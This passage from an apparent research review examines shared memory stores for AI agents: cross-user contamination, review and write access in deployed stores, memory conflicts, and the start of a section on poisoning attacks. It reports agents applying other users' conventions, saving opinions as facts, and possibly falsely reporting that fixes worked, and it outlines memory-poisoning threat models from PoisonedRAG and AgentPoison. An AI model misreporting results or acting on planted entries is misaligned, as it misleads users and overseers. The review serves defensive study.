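This happened despite several precautions. The system reserved seven of the ten places for the current user's preferences, labelled each of the rest with its source, and told the agent that the current user's preferences took priority. On VitaBench, the instructions also prohibited copying other people's choices into final actions. Without the reserved places, an average of fewer than two of the ten preferences belonged to the current user, and performance dropped further.

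Hu and colleagues searched the failed tasks for cases where an agent had followed another user's preference. In one, a user whose memory specified extra ice asked for a particular milk tea. Qwen ordered it hot, as another user once had, and attributed the choice to the requesting user's own earlier preference. In another case, DeepSeek retrieved another user's preference for business class and bought a business-class ticket to Seoul for someone who should have flown economy. These are examples of cross-user contamination, in which an entry that was right for one person harms another.

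A case counted as confirmed only if a language model judged it to be misuse three times out of three. By this standard, agents misused other people's preferences in 3.45% of the 6,809 failed VitaBench tasks where such preferences were present, and in 3.38% of the 4,904 such tasks on MemoryCode. Gemma's rate was 10.69% on MemoryCode and 1.18% on VitaBench, while DeepSeek's was 0.33% on MemoryCode and 4.88% on VitaBench.

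The true rates could be higher, since the researchers didn't measure how many cases their initial screening missed. Accepting two positive judgements out of three would raise Gemma's MemoryCode figure to 17.13%. But the judge was Qwen, one of the models under test, and it could also have wrongly accepted some cases, which would make the true rates lower.

### Other systems show gains with less certain causes

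The idea of a common memory for agents is older than ShareMem. *INMS* (Gao and Zhang, 2024) tested nine agents that wrote poems, solved word puzzles or made plans. A language model scored each answer, and the system stored the good ones with their prompts as examples for later tasks. Every agent did better with three stored examples than with none, whether it ran on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 or a small Mistral model. With GPT-4o, limerick scores for similarity to reference texts rose from 0.52 to 0.93, while sonnet scores rose only from 0.52 to 0.54.

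An agent writing limericks could retrieve its own earlier limericks as well as other agents' poems. Gao and Zhang didn't separate the effects of these two sources and left that analysis for later work, so little of the gain might come from sharing.

They also filled three quarters of the initial store with biased examples. Performance fell at first but recovered nearly to its usual level as better examples accumulated. The biased examples had scored around 0 or 50, well below the 81 needed for admission, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if bad examples scored high enough to be admitted.

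*Agent KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) built a shared store from thousands of benchmark tasks. With the store, a GPT-4.1 agent's success rate on GAIA, a test for general assistants, rose from 55.15% to 61.21%, or ten more correct answers out of 165. But the agent with the store also received feedback on its first attempt and tried again, while the agent without it tried only once. When the agent went through the same process without retrieving anything from the store, it scored 57.58%, so the store accounts for about six of the ten additional answers.

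As with TeachMe, new information also made some correct answers wrong, which the total does not show. The agent with the store corrected 25 of the original errors but introduced 15 new ones.

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight users over six days. Each night, a model reviewed the records of that day's work, including errors and failed commands, and revised the agents' skills, which are written procedures for particular kinds of work. The system tested the revisions overnight and adopted only those that performed better than the existing versions. Some adopted skills were simple, such as checking that a file exists before opening it. The published scores rose in all four task categories, by 6.33 to 11.82 percentage points.

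Ma and colleagues measured these gains relative to the first day and had no comparison group of users learning alone, so the results don't show how much pooling contributed. Some of the improvement also came without any new skill. The safety score rose from 24% to 32% on a retest after a night when the system made no changes, and 4.55 of the 11.82 points gained in search came the same way. Variation between runs could explain both increases. The researchers describe the study as a small-scale test.

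*FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared sharing with learning alone. Three agents worked through 20 families of tasks, such as planning factory capacity and extracting data from scanned documents. After each round, each agent sent the server proposed changes to its own skills, but not the full record of its work. Another agent on the server then revised each agent's skill library, using what the others had learned. With three identical agents, the average success rate was 45.8%, compared with 37.4% when each learned alone. With three different models, the average gain was 5.82 percentage points.

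These gains are larger than ShareMem's, but some of them may not have come from other agents' experience. The server's agent edited the libraries in several stages, while an agent learning alone used a single model call. The server also kept the libraries shorter, which could have helped if unedited stores are as unhelpful here as they were on MemoryCode. A fairer test would have given the agents learning alone the same editor.

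Some agents got worse on particular tasks. The Kimi model's success rate at auditing distribution centres fell from 75% to 50% after it received skills that other models had helped to develop.

### One store for everyone or separate versions?

Several studies tested whether everyone should receive the same entries. Gao and Zhang compared separate stores for poetry, puzzles and plans with a single store for all three, and the separate stores gave better results with every model.

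Priority by scope had a weaker effect in ShareMem. Qwen scored 47.16% on Mind2Web when the retriever preferred procedures from the right website, and 46.22% when it ranked all procedures by similarity alone. Gemma scored slightly lower with the website preference (43.13%) than without it (43.33%). Both methods beat local memory with both models, so access to other users' procedures mattered more here than how the retriever ranked them.

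Yang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for separate versions. On five of their 20 task families, they replaced the tailored libraries with a single skill per family, shared by all three models. Success rates fell by 9.8 percentage points for Qwen and GLM-5, and by 12.2 for Kimi.

Their results for the same families also make it possible to calculate how the common skills compare with learning alone:

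| Model | Learning alone (calculated) | Common skills | Tailored skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 48.8% | 48.8% | 58.5% |
| GLM-5 | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.0% | 43.9% | 56.1% |

On average, the common skills helped the other two models but not Qwen. The five families contain only 41 tasks, so one task changes a score by 2.4 points. Still, a procedure that suits one model can evidently be less useful to another, even when both do the same job for users who want the same result.

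### Nobody tested real users teaching each other

None of these five studies observed people adding to a shared store during their own work. Real people made Mind2Web's recordings, but for a benchmark, and Hu and colleagues later assigned the recordings to simulated users. The users in VitaBench and MemoryCode came with the datasets. Ma and colleagues simulated their eight users, Yang and colleagues used three agents, and Gao and Zhang used nine. Tang and colleagues had no users, since they extracted their entries from records of agents working on benchmark tasks.

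Benchmarks also show quickly and fairly reliably whether a task succeeded, which workplaces usually don't. ShareMem used full marks on VitaBench to decide which tasks to learn from, and the agents in FederatedSkill received a score after each attempt. In the shop, Ines's agent might have to guess whether the kettle exchange had gone well from her next message, if she sent one.

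## Which shared knowledge stores are in use, and who may write to them?

Real users can already teach each other through shared stores. Several organisations opened such stores in 2026, mostly for coding agents, which are language models that write and run code. Coding suits a shared store because programmers at different companies use the same libraries and online services, so their agents tend to hit the same faults. The stores differ most in who checks an entry before it reaches another user's agent.

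### Stack Overflow for Agents

Stack Overflow opened the beta version of its store, Stack Overflow for Agents, in June 2026. Agents read and write through an API, an interface for programs, and Stack Overflow wants them to search it before they attempt anything unfamiliar. If the search finds nothing and the agent has something to add, it drafts a post of one of three types:

- A Question describes an unsolved problem, what the agent has tried and where it is stuck.
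- A "Today I Learned" post covers a fix: what was broken, what the agent tried, what worked and why.
- A Blueprint describes a design that works for many similar systems, along with its trade-offs and the conditions under which it fails.

Blueprints have to meet the highest standard because a bad one can mislead every agent building that kind of system, while a mistaken post about one version of one library would do less damage.

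Every agent belongs to a person, who claims it by signing in with a Stack Overflow account. The agent's profile shows that person's name and reputation, the score that users earn on the site. Stack Overflow ties the agent's accuracy to that reputation. According to TechStrong TV's *Verified Knowledge for AI Coding Agents*, a summary of an interview with Stack Overflow's vice-president of product, any coding assistant can register.

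The owner is also supposed to check each post before publication. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* reports that publication requires this approval, but Stack Overflow's launch post mentions only a skill file, a set of written instructions for the agent, which includes showing the draft to its owner first. Agents sometimes ignore instructions, so approval is enforced only if the server also rejects unapproved posts, and the launch post doesn't mention such a check.

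The other stores all check contributions after publication. *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, a programmer's blog post, describes a platform where an agent that has applied a post can report that it worked as written, worked with changes, or didn't work. These reports count for more than votes, and agents earn reputation by making them rather than by posting. The blogger notes that an agent may report success when its fix has failed. Even if every report were accurate, the first agents to try a new post would have little except its owner's reputation to judge it by.

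Many of the site's established users disliked the idea. According to the same blog post, the announcement scored minus 48 on Meta, the forum where users discuss Stack Overflow itself, and all twelve replies were critical. The most popular reply was a question about how the company would make money from the service. Others complained that its terms of service banned AI agents, and that the new posts lacked the Creative Commons licence that lets people reuse answers from the main site. A vote on Meta measures opinion, not use, but Stack Overflow was relying on the reputations of users like these to make the new store trustworthy.

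### From proposal to team store in cq

Mozilla.ai released its own store, cq, in March 2026. The launch post, *cq*, presented it as a working proof of concept. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026) set out a much larger plan. Some of cq's documentation mixes the proof of concept with the larger plan.

An entry in cq, called a "knowledge unit", has a short summary for an agent to scan, a fuller explanation, a recommended action, and tags for the subject and programming language. Wilson's sample unit is about the payments company Stripe. Online services answer each request with a code, normally 200 for success and 429 for a refusal because of too many requests. In the sample, Stripe sends 200 even when it has refused a request because there were too many, and mentions the error only in the body of its reply. The recommended action is to read the body before assuming the request succeeded.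 The sample also lists 847 confirmations from 312 organisations, but these numbers are illustrative.

Wilson's plan has three tiers: a local store on one user's machine, a private store for an organisation, and a public store called the Global Commons. Suppose the refund-policy shop runs a cq server for its staff, and a developer there asks an agent to connect the shop's website to Stripe. The steps below draw on cq's *Architecture* guide and on *cq*, a review of the code by the knowledge-base project Commonplace. The review covers a version from before June 2026.

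1. The agent's instructions tell it to search cq before it starts. It searches by subject tag and finds nothing about Stripe.
2. The agent loses time to the hidden error, works out the cause and proposes a unit. The developer can also run a command at the end of the session that makes the agent look back for lessons it missed and ask which ones to submit.
3. The software sends the unit to the shop's server. If it can't reach the server, it keeps the unit on the developer's machine and tries again the next time cq starts.
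4. The server marks the unit as pending and leaves it out of all search results until a person approves it on a review page.
5. A colleague's agent, working on another Stripe task, finds the approved unit. The search ranks units by their relevance multiplied by a confidence score, which starts at 0.5.
6. If the advice works, the colleague's agent can confirm the unit, which adds 0.1 to its confidence. If the advice is wrong or out of date, the agent can flag it, which subtracts 0.15.

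Five confirmations would take the score from 0.5 to 1, and two flags would cancel three confirmations.

The reviewer in step 4 has little evidence. The Commonplace review found that a unit has no link to the session it came from, so the reviewer can only judge whether a short piece of advice sounds right. Wilson accepts this limit because no reviewer can recreate the conditions the agent was working in. The owner of an agent on Stack Overflow may have watched the fix work, but they are vouching for their own agent.

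### The public tier is still mostly a plan

In Wilson's plan, the shop could then nominate its Stripe unit for the Global Commons. The agent would remove anything specific to the shop, and reviewers for the commons would accept the unit, reject it or merge it with others. In Wilson's example of a merger, three organisations separately find that payment companies sometimes send the same notification more than once, and reviewers combine their units into one general rule to record each notification and ignore repeats. A person with no organisation could nominate a unit directly from their own machine.

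Wilson also proposes rules for the reviewers. New contributors could propose units but not review them, and only trusted reviewers could decide what enters the commons. Nobody could review their own unit, and reviewers who often approved units that turned out to be bad would lose the right to review. The *Architecture* guide adds that a contributor's good record wouldn't exempt their next unit from review.

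The public cannot yet add knowledge to cq's commons. When Mozilla.ai launched a hosted service, *cq exchange*, in June 2026, anyone could search the commons but only Mozilla.ai could add to it. The *Introduction* to cq's documentation still lists public nominations as a future feature, though Mozilla.ai's *Contributing* guide already refers to a separate agreement for people who contribute knowledge to the commons.

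The hosted service also gives each user a private space, where they accept or reject what their own agents propose. Shared spaces for organisations are also planned. For now, Mozilla.ai can teach every user of the hosted service, but those users can't teach each other. A team that wants to share lessons has to run its own server, as the shop does in the example.

Within a team store, the released software also does less than planned. The *Architecture* guide shows cq screening each proposal for personal data, hidden instructions to the model and poor quality, but the Commonplace review found no such check in the code for proposing or searching. Wilson wants confidence to fall when nobody has confirmed a unit for 90 days, but the review found no such rule. He also wants confirmations from three independent organisations to count for more than 800 from two, whereas in the code every confirmation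 adds the same 0.1 to a unit's confidence.

Wilson's plan keeps the local copy of a unit in use whatever the reviewers decide. In the code, however, cq deletes the local copy of a stored unit after sending it to the server, and the server hides the unit until someone approves it. That would mean the developer's own agent can't look up its lesson while the unit is waiting for review, and loses it if the reviewer rejects it. Mozilla.ai may have changed this since the code was reviewed, as it warns users to expect disruptive changes to the software.

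### Context Hub and WikiKB

Context Hub, a narrower project led by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, stores pages of current documentation for coding agents to read before they write code. These agents learned from old examples, so they often use online services in ways that no longer work.

In *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work* (2026), Ng describes how agents can report mistakes or gaps in a page to the people who maintain it. Agents do this unless the user turns the feature off. Ng thinks agents might one day update the pages themselves.

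The pages are text files in a public code repository, and the project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Context Hub*, invites outside contributions. An outsider can submit a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can accept or decline. freeCodeCamp's *How to Use Context Hub (chub) to Build a Companion Relevance Engine* describes submitting one. An agent can also attach notes to a page, but these stay on the user's machine, so what one user's agent learns reaches other users only if someone writes it into the page.

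GitHub Next's *WikiKB* stores its pages in the wiki that comes with every GitHub repository. A user can import a document, a web page or a set of GitHub issues (problems and requests that people post about a project). WikiKB turns each one into a readable page that notes where it came from, and the wiki records every change. People and agents can search the same pages.

GitHub Next doesn't specify who may write to the store, though this presumably depends on the wiki's settings. It describes no review before an import and no way for an agent to report that a page was wrong. The import can also include comments on issues, which any GitHub user can usually post on a public project, so someone without permission to edit the wiki could still get text into the store.

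### Assistants that serve a whole workplace

GitHub's Copilot Memory and Anthropic's Claude Tag build up shared entries as people work. Delphina, an assistant with one knowledge base for everyone in a workspace, gathers proposed changes into batches for review. Reviewers can see what each batch would change, why the assistant proposed it and whose approval it needs. Some people's changes can skip review, but all others take effect only after the required reviewers approve them.

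Delphina also prevents reviewers from approving a batch of changes if someone has altered the knowledge base in a way that conflicts with it while it was waiting. Whatever produced the batch has to propose it again using the current version. The shop could need this if one manager raised the refund limit to 300 euros while another was still reviewing a batch that repeated the old limit.

Each workspace has a file inside the knowledge base that sets out who reviews which changes. This makes the rules easy to find, but anyone who could edit the file without approval could remove the approval requirement everywhere else.

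Stack Internal, Stack Overflow's product for companies, can build its store by turning uploaded files, or pages from the workplace wiki Confluence, into pairs of questions and answers. Stack Overflow's *Ingestion Review User Guide* explains that these pairs remain drafts, hidden from ordinary users, until someone reviews and publishes them. The software also records each pair's source, so a person who uploaded the wrong document can delete everything made from it in one step.

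### Operators publish almost no figures

Stack Overflow's launch post, Mozilla.ai's launch posts and documentation for cq, and GitHub Next's description of WikiKB all omit the number of agents and posts, the share of posts that work, and the number of abuse attempts.

The available numbers for cq mostly measure interest rather than use. Mozilla.ai reports that cq went from 2 to more than 1,100 stars on GitHub, but stars are public bookmarks that people can give to software they have never run. The cq page on skills.sh, a directory of add-ons for agents, shows 12 installs. skills.sh is only one of several ways to install cq, so the total could be much higher.

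Ng reported more than 5,000 stars for Context Hub in its first week or so, and the Ecosyste.ms listing later showed 13,476. He also reported that the collection grew from under 100 documents to almost 1,000 in a week, but that total combines outside contributions with documents from his own team, which was building a research agent to help write them. The total doesn't measure how much users taught each other or how many documents were accurate.

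### Write access, review and feedback

The table covers what each operator offers now and leaves out planned features. A dash means that the sources above don't describe the feature.

| Store | Who can write | Review before others see an entry | How readers report results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow for Agents | Agents whose owners have a Stack Overflow account | The agent's instructions tell it to ask its owner | Votes, replies and reports of whether the advice worked |
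| cq on a team's own server | The team's agents | A person approves or rejects each unit | Agents confirm or flag units |
| cq exchange, public commons | Mozilla.ai only | Mozilla.ai selects the units | – |
| Context Hub | Maintainers, and outsiders whose changes they accept | Maintainers decide on outside changes | Agents send feedback to maintainers |
| WikiKB | – | – | – |
| Delphina | People in the workspace and the assistant | Required reviewers approve each batch, with some people exempt | – |
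| Stack Internal, imported documents | People who can import documents | Someone reviews and publishes each draft | – |

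## What goes wrong when every contributor is honest?

Suppose the shop is in Brussels, and its owner opens a second one in Lisbon, where staff need a manager's approval only for refunds above 300 euros. Both shops use the same assistant and the same knowledge store. Rui, who works in Lisbon, asks whether he can refund 260 euros. The retriever finds Ines's rule about refunds above 200 euros, so the assistant tells him to get a manager's approval that he doesn't need. If the store held only Lisbon's limit, the error would be worse, because Tom in Brussels would refund 260 euros without the approval he does need.

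Ines left Brussels out of her sentence because everyone who used the assistant at the time worked there. She didn't lie or make a mistake, but the system applied her rule outside Brussels, which is a scope error.

### How one user's convention becomes another user's wrong answer

ShareMem's agents made scope errors with other people's drinks and plane seats. Yang, Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind FederatedSkill) studied such errors directly in *No Attacker Needed* (2026). The paper uses the term "unintentional cross-user contamination" for cases where one user's request is harmless, but something stored from it is reused out of context and gives a second user a worse result.

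The second user's result might have been bad anyway, so the researchers ran each of the later tasks twice. In slightly simplified notation:

$$y^- = f(x, R(S, x)) \qquad y^+ = f(x, R(S^+, x))$$

Here $x$ is the second user's task, $R$ reads from the store, and $f$ is the agent. $S$ and $S^+$ are the store before and after the first user's request. A case counts as contamination if the added material makes $y^+$ worse than $y^-$. The researchers used only tasks that the agent got right without that material.

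They describe three types of contamination:

- Semantic contamination passes on one user's meaning of a term. A user asked a hospital agent for the five most frequent lab tests and wanted microbiology cultures included. The next user asked the plain question and got a list with cultures in it.
- Transformation contamination passes on a way of processing or presenting results. A user wanted hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero" for an internal dashboard. The next user asked how many visits a different patient had made, and got "nonzero" when the answer was 1.
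- Procedural contamination passes on a way of working. A user ranked medical procedures by how many patients had undergone them. The next user wanted to know how often staff had performed each one, and got the wrong top three.

The researchers tested two designs, both with GPT-4o. EHRAgent answers questions about patient records by writing database code. Each entry in its memory contains an earlier question, the background knowledge used and the code that answered it. For a new question, the agent uses similar entries as examples. The other design, MURMUR, is an assistant in a simulated Slack workspace. It keeps everyone's conversations in a single history that the model can read, rather than in separate entries.

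Each cell in the table shows how often contamination occurred, first in the unprotected system and then in a version that cleaned each interaction before storing it. MIMIC-III and eICU are hospital databases used with EHRAgent.

| Tasks | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
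| Slack | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |

The overall rates of 57% to 71% don't estimate how often this happens in a real workplace. The researchers wrote 34 conventions by hand, each designed to cause an error if reused, and paired them with later tasks on the same subject. EHRAgent retrieved four of the only five entries in its memory, so it was almost certain to retrieve the one that caused trouble. Several cells in the table also depend on just three conventions.

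The experiment shows that a model will often adopt someone else's convention when it sees it, even if the convention comes with a limit. The user who wanted "zero" or "nonzero" had explicitly requested that format for internal dashboards, but the agent also used it elsewhere.

Most of these errors would also be hard to notice. In the unprotected eICU tests, the agent gave a wrong answer in 98% of failures and no answer in the other 2%. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complex database, 41% of failures produced no answer, probably because the borrowed code was more likely to crash.

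### Why cleaning worked on conversations but not on code

In the cleaning step, a model rewrites each interaction before the system stores it. The model keeps the basic task, the facts and the useful steps, and removes personal preferences, special definitions and local habits. If it can't separate what to keep from what to remove, the system stores nothing from that interaction.

This cleaning step nearly eliminated contamination in Slack, which stored only conversation. In EHRAgent, it cleaned the text of an entry but left the code largely unchanged, and the agent copied the code. For example, one user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed between two hospital measurements, and wanted only the size of the change. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest, when it should have compared the first with the last. The cleaning step removed the request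 for the size alone, but the agent still used the old code for the next user and answered 26 instead of −1.

This example mixes contamination with an ordinary coding error, since subtracting the lowest reading from the highest was already a poor answer to the first user's question. Cleaning can also make a bad entry harder to spot. Here it removed the words that might have warned a reader and left a plain question paired with code that answers a different one.

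Some conventions would be easier to remove from code than others. Rounding may be a single function call, which a program could find and delete. A rule such as counting patients instead of events can affect how the code joins tables and the order of its steps, so there may be no single line to delete. This is consistent with the small improvements for procedural contamination.

The results for transformation contamination are less consistent. Cleaning cut it from 67% to 7% on eICU but only from 69% to 47% on MIMIC-III, although the conventions were similar. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to MIMIC-III's more complex database, where the agent has more trouble writing its own code and so is more likely to copy what it retrieves. They suggest, but didn't test, having the agent write new code from a cleaned description each time. The agent would then have to redo some of the work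 that a stored procedure saves.

### Opinions turn into facts when agents save them

In many systems, a model writes the entry and can leave out a statement's limits. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents save a user's passing claim and what happens to it afterwards.

In one of the researchers' tasks, a user who runs a home-organising business says that decluttering is destructive because it erases personal history. After five messages, the researchers delete the conversation but keep any notes the agent saved. The user then starts a new conversation, asks for a short guide to help clients begin on a cluttered room, and asks two neutral questions about the guide. If the guide tells clients to keep everything, the user's earlier opinion may have influenced it through the notes.

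The researchers presented each of 100 claims as an opinion, as a note to remember, as a fact about the situation and as a procedure. They introduced each version in four ways, such as all at once or gradually. This made 1,600 tasks, which they ran with 16 models in each of two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw.

In 38.8% of runs, the saved material gave the claim a higher status than the user had, turning it into a lasting preference, a background fact or a reusable procedure. In 25.0% of runs, the saved material no longer showed that the claim came from the user or was uncertain. These rates were 75.2% and 53.5% when the agent had agreed to remember or apply the claim. In the shop, Ines might say she thinks the refund limit should be 300 euros, and the assistant might save "The refund limit is 300 euros".

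How users presented a claim strongly affected whether agents saved it. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims presented as notes to remember but 23% of those presented as opinions. OpenClaw saved 77% of procedures and 7% of opinions.

Mao and colleagues measured how scope widened in the later answers rather than in the notes. For 18 of the claims, they deliberately asked later questions about a different subject. The failure rate on these questions was 43.4% when the agent had saved the claim and 17.8% when it hadn't. Across all the tasks, the rates were 68.1% and 35.6%. These rates average four kinds of failure: siding with the claim, reasoning from it, treating it as an established fact, and extending it beyond its original scope.

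The 35.6% needs explaining, because a claim that the agent never saved can't have influenced a new conversation. Some answers presumably agreed with the claim by coincidence, and the researchers may have missed some saved notes. The judge was a language model whose scores came within one point of human ratings, on a five-point scale, in 88% of cases. That is a fairly loose standard when a score of 3 already counts as failure.

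So the best measure of the harm from saving is the difference of 32.5 points. Even this may overstate the harm, since an agent is probably more likely to save a claim it would have agreed with anyway. But among runs of the same task, the difference was still 28.4 points, and it was positive for all 32 combinations of model and agent program.

Newer models did much better overall. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. The newest models in four families saved fewer claims than their predecessors, but they still failed much more often when they had saved the claim (40.8%) than when they hadn't (16.8%).

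An honest user who notices the problem might take the remark back. Retracting it over two messages barely helped on MiniMax-M3, the only model tested this way. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate on questions about the same subject fell from 36.3% to 33.6%. The rate was 30.3% when the user instead asked the agent to correct or delete the note itself.

Each of these tests involved one user, who could at least remember making the remark. In a shared store, the person asking for the guide might be a colleague who never heard it.

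Adding the contributor's name to an entry may not be enough to make the model cautious. In an example from *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Mem0, a memory product that condenses conversations into facts, turned a remark about Alice's promotion into the statement that she had administrator clearance. An agent that controlled access then let her in 81% of the time. The rate was the same when the entry began with "a user states" but dropped to zero with "a user thinks", so the agent was responding to how certain the wording was and ignoring who had said it.

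A record of the source still helps whoever checks the store. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that without a record of where an entry came from and how it was changed, a later check can examine only the entry's wording. A reviewer would see "The refund limit is 300 euros" but couldn't tell that Ines had only been making a suggestion.

### BeliefBank and the two refund limits

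Once a store contains limits from both shops, its entries appear to contradict each other. The MemPrompt and TeachMe teams suggested BeliefBank for this kind of problem. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built it for one model's answers about animals and plants, not for a store with many contributors.

BeliefBank records each answer as a sentence marked true or false, with a confidence between 0 and 1. It also has constraints, such as that nothing can be both a bird and a fish, and each constraint has a penalty for breaking it. A program called a solver then looks for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total cost:

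$$\text{cost} = \sum_{\text{answers changed}} \text{confidence} + \sum_{\text{constraints broken}} \text{penalty}$$

For instance, the model had answered that a pine is a plant and also that it is a vertebrate. Because it had also answered that a pine is a tree, marking "a pine is a plant" as false would have broken further constraints. Marking "a pine is a vertebrate" as false broke fewer constraints and was correct.

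The constraints raised the F1 score, which penalises both accepting false statements and missing true ones, from 69.3 to 85.8. They also introduced some errors. The model had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because rats have tails and catch mice. Together, these weak clues outweighed a strong constraint against the change.

Now suppose the shop's store contains "The approval limit is 200 euros" with confidence 0.8 and "The approval limit is 300 euros" with confidence 0.6. A constraint allows only one limit. BeliefBank expresses this as two rules, one for each direction: if the limit is 200 it isn't 300, and if it is 300 it isn't 200. Each has a penalty of 1, so accepting both entries costs 2. (The real system also multiplies the confidences by a tuned factor, which is left at 1 here.)

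| Entries marked true | Cost of changing entries | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Only 200 euros | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Only 300 euros | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

The solver keeps the 200-euro limit and marks the 300-euro limit as false, even though it is true in Lisbon. This discards the only correct entry for Rui, who will now get a wrong answer every time instead of only when the retriever picks the Brussels rule. Marking one entry as false would be sensible if both were about Brussels and one was a mistake.

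More confirmations wouldn't necessarily help. If each confirmation raises an entry's confidence score, as it does in cq, a score of 0.8 might only reflect that more people work in Brussels. As the score for the Brussels limit kept rising, the Lisbon limit would look less and less credible.

The solver would make the right choice if each entry named its shop. "The limit in Brussels is 200 euros" and "The limit in Lisbon is 300 euros" don't break the constraint, so the solver can keep both without penalty. The error occurred because the original two sentences didn't say which shop they applied to, and no method of weighing them could have recovered that information.

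### Current memory systems confuse different kinds of conflict

Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, tested six newer memory systems on three kinds of conflict:

- Something changes, as when a user moves to another city, and the system should use the newer statement.
- A later statement is false, as when it contradicts a user's true birthplace, and the system should keep the older one.
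- Both statements are true under different conditions, as when a user prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

The researchers generated long histories for 12 simulated users, with an average of 52 conversations and 124 questions each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Something changed | Later statement false | Different conditions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
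| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% | 55% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% | 49% |
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% | 45% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% | 36% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% | 36% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% | 28% |

Even the best system answered little more than half of the questions correctly on average. One of the researchers works for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, so an independent test of the ranking would be useful. *EMIR²* (2026), which presents a newer memory system, doesn't seem to provide one, since it lists exactly the same scores for these six systems.

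LangMem was the best at changes and the worst at conditions, as would be expected from a system that replaces old statements with new ones. In the shop, such a system would overwrite the Brussels limit as soon as someone entered the Lisbon limit.

The scores of 84% for conditions are less reassuring than they look, because the questions named the preference and asked when it applied, for instance when the user likes milk. A system could answer correctly just by having kept the condition in the entry. Rui's question is harder because he asks about a refund without mentioning Lisbon, so the system has to work out that his location matters.

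The systems also rarely recognised contradictions, which they must do before they can ask anyone to resolve them. When asked directly whether the history contained conflicting statements of the second kind, no system recognised them more than about 25% of the time. Memobase gave the right answer to 42% of those questions but recognised the contradiction in only 7%.

Tao and colleagues also added true statements about other people in each user's life, such as where a relative lives, and all six systems did worse with them. This is a bad sign for shared stores, where most entries come from other people. But the benchmark doesn't test shared stores, and *LatticeMind* (2026) notes that recent memory benchmarks mostly cover conversations or single agents. The older statement was also always the true one in MemConflict's false contradictions, whereas in a shared store Ines's old entry could be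 the mistake and her colleague's new one the correction.

### Some disagreements can be settled and others can't

If two employees in Brussels give different refund limits for their shop, they disagree about a fact. A manager or the written policy can settle it, and someone should then remove the wrong entry. If both entries stayed, Tom's answer would depend on which one the retriever ranked higher.

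Ines and Rui are each right about their own shop, so they only seem to disagree. Evidence can settle this too, but the right response is to keep both entries and state which shop each one applies to.

Contributors can also disagree about conventions. In one example from Yang and colleagues, "last year" could mean the previous calendar year or the past twelve months, and evidence about patients would not show which analyst was right. The system could store each meaning with the people or reports that use it, or choose a default and state it in the answer so that the reader can object.

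People can also agree that the limit is 200 euros but disagree about whether it should be. That disagreement is about values, and may depend on how much they trust junior staff or how much they mind keeping customers waiting. Tom is asking what the limit is, so his answer shouldn't include opinions about what it should be. If an agent saves such an opinion as a fact, the store will seem to contain two conflicting facts.

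It would also be a mistake to treat every disagreement as a matter of perspective. If an employee wrongly believes that the limit is 2,000 euros, labelling the entry as that employee's view doesn't make it true. The employee would keep getting wrong answers, now based on the stored entry.

Even in research, it can be hard to tell an error from a difference of opinion. Mao and colleagues took half of their claims from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The benchmark treated the top comment as the correct judgement, but a popular comment is much weaker evidence than a policy document, so some of the recorded failures may be reasonable disagreements with the majority. The main finding doesn't depend on these claims, since saving raised the failure rate by 38.4 points on the preference tasks and by 31.5 points on the social ones.

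Some recent designs do handle stored items according to their kind. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a model first judges what each item is and whom it concerns. If an item's status is unclear, ordinary code excludes it from the answer if it is a belief or an unverified fact, but keeps it as supporting information if it is a current preference or constraint. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) labels every stored claim with its kind, authority and scope, and by default applies a person's statements only to that person.

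That default would have prevented Rui's problem, but it would also have stopped Ines's rule from reaching Tom. A shared store needs scopes between one person and everyone, and somebody has to set them. Ines could have been asked whether her rule was for her, her shop or the whole company, but before the Lisbon shop opened, she might have correctly answered that it was for the whole company.

Voting can't easily show where a rule applies. A simple majority would favour Brussels because it has more staff, and even a scheme that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree would only measure support for a rule. Labels are more useful, including for places with no entry yet. If the owner opens a third shop in Porto, the assistant can see that neither limit covers it and tell the staff there to ask.

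## How can a malicious contributor poison a shared store?

Suppose Karel, a temporary worker at the Brussels shop, wants his friends to return goods for cash without a manager checking the sale. He needs the assistant to tell Tom that a 260-euro refund requires no approval. One entry in the shared store might be enough, and Karel wouldn't have to speak to Tom or change the model.

Researchers have built and measured such attacks since 2024. Success rates are often high but depend heavily on what the attacker can do and what else the store contains.

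### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Security researchers start from a threat model, which describes the attacker's aims, knowledge and access. The threat model matters as much as the success rate, because an attack that nearly always works poses little danger if it requires a password that only the operator has.

Karel wants the assistant to give a false answer to one question. A company might want it to promote the company's product. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) mentions biased brand recommendations and false reports of a bankruptcy. If the model can take actions, the attacker may want a harmful one. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a self-driving car that stops suddenly and a hospital agent that deletes patient information.

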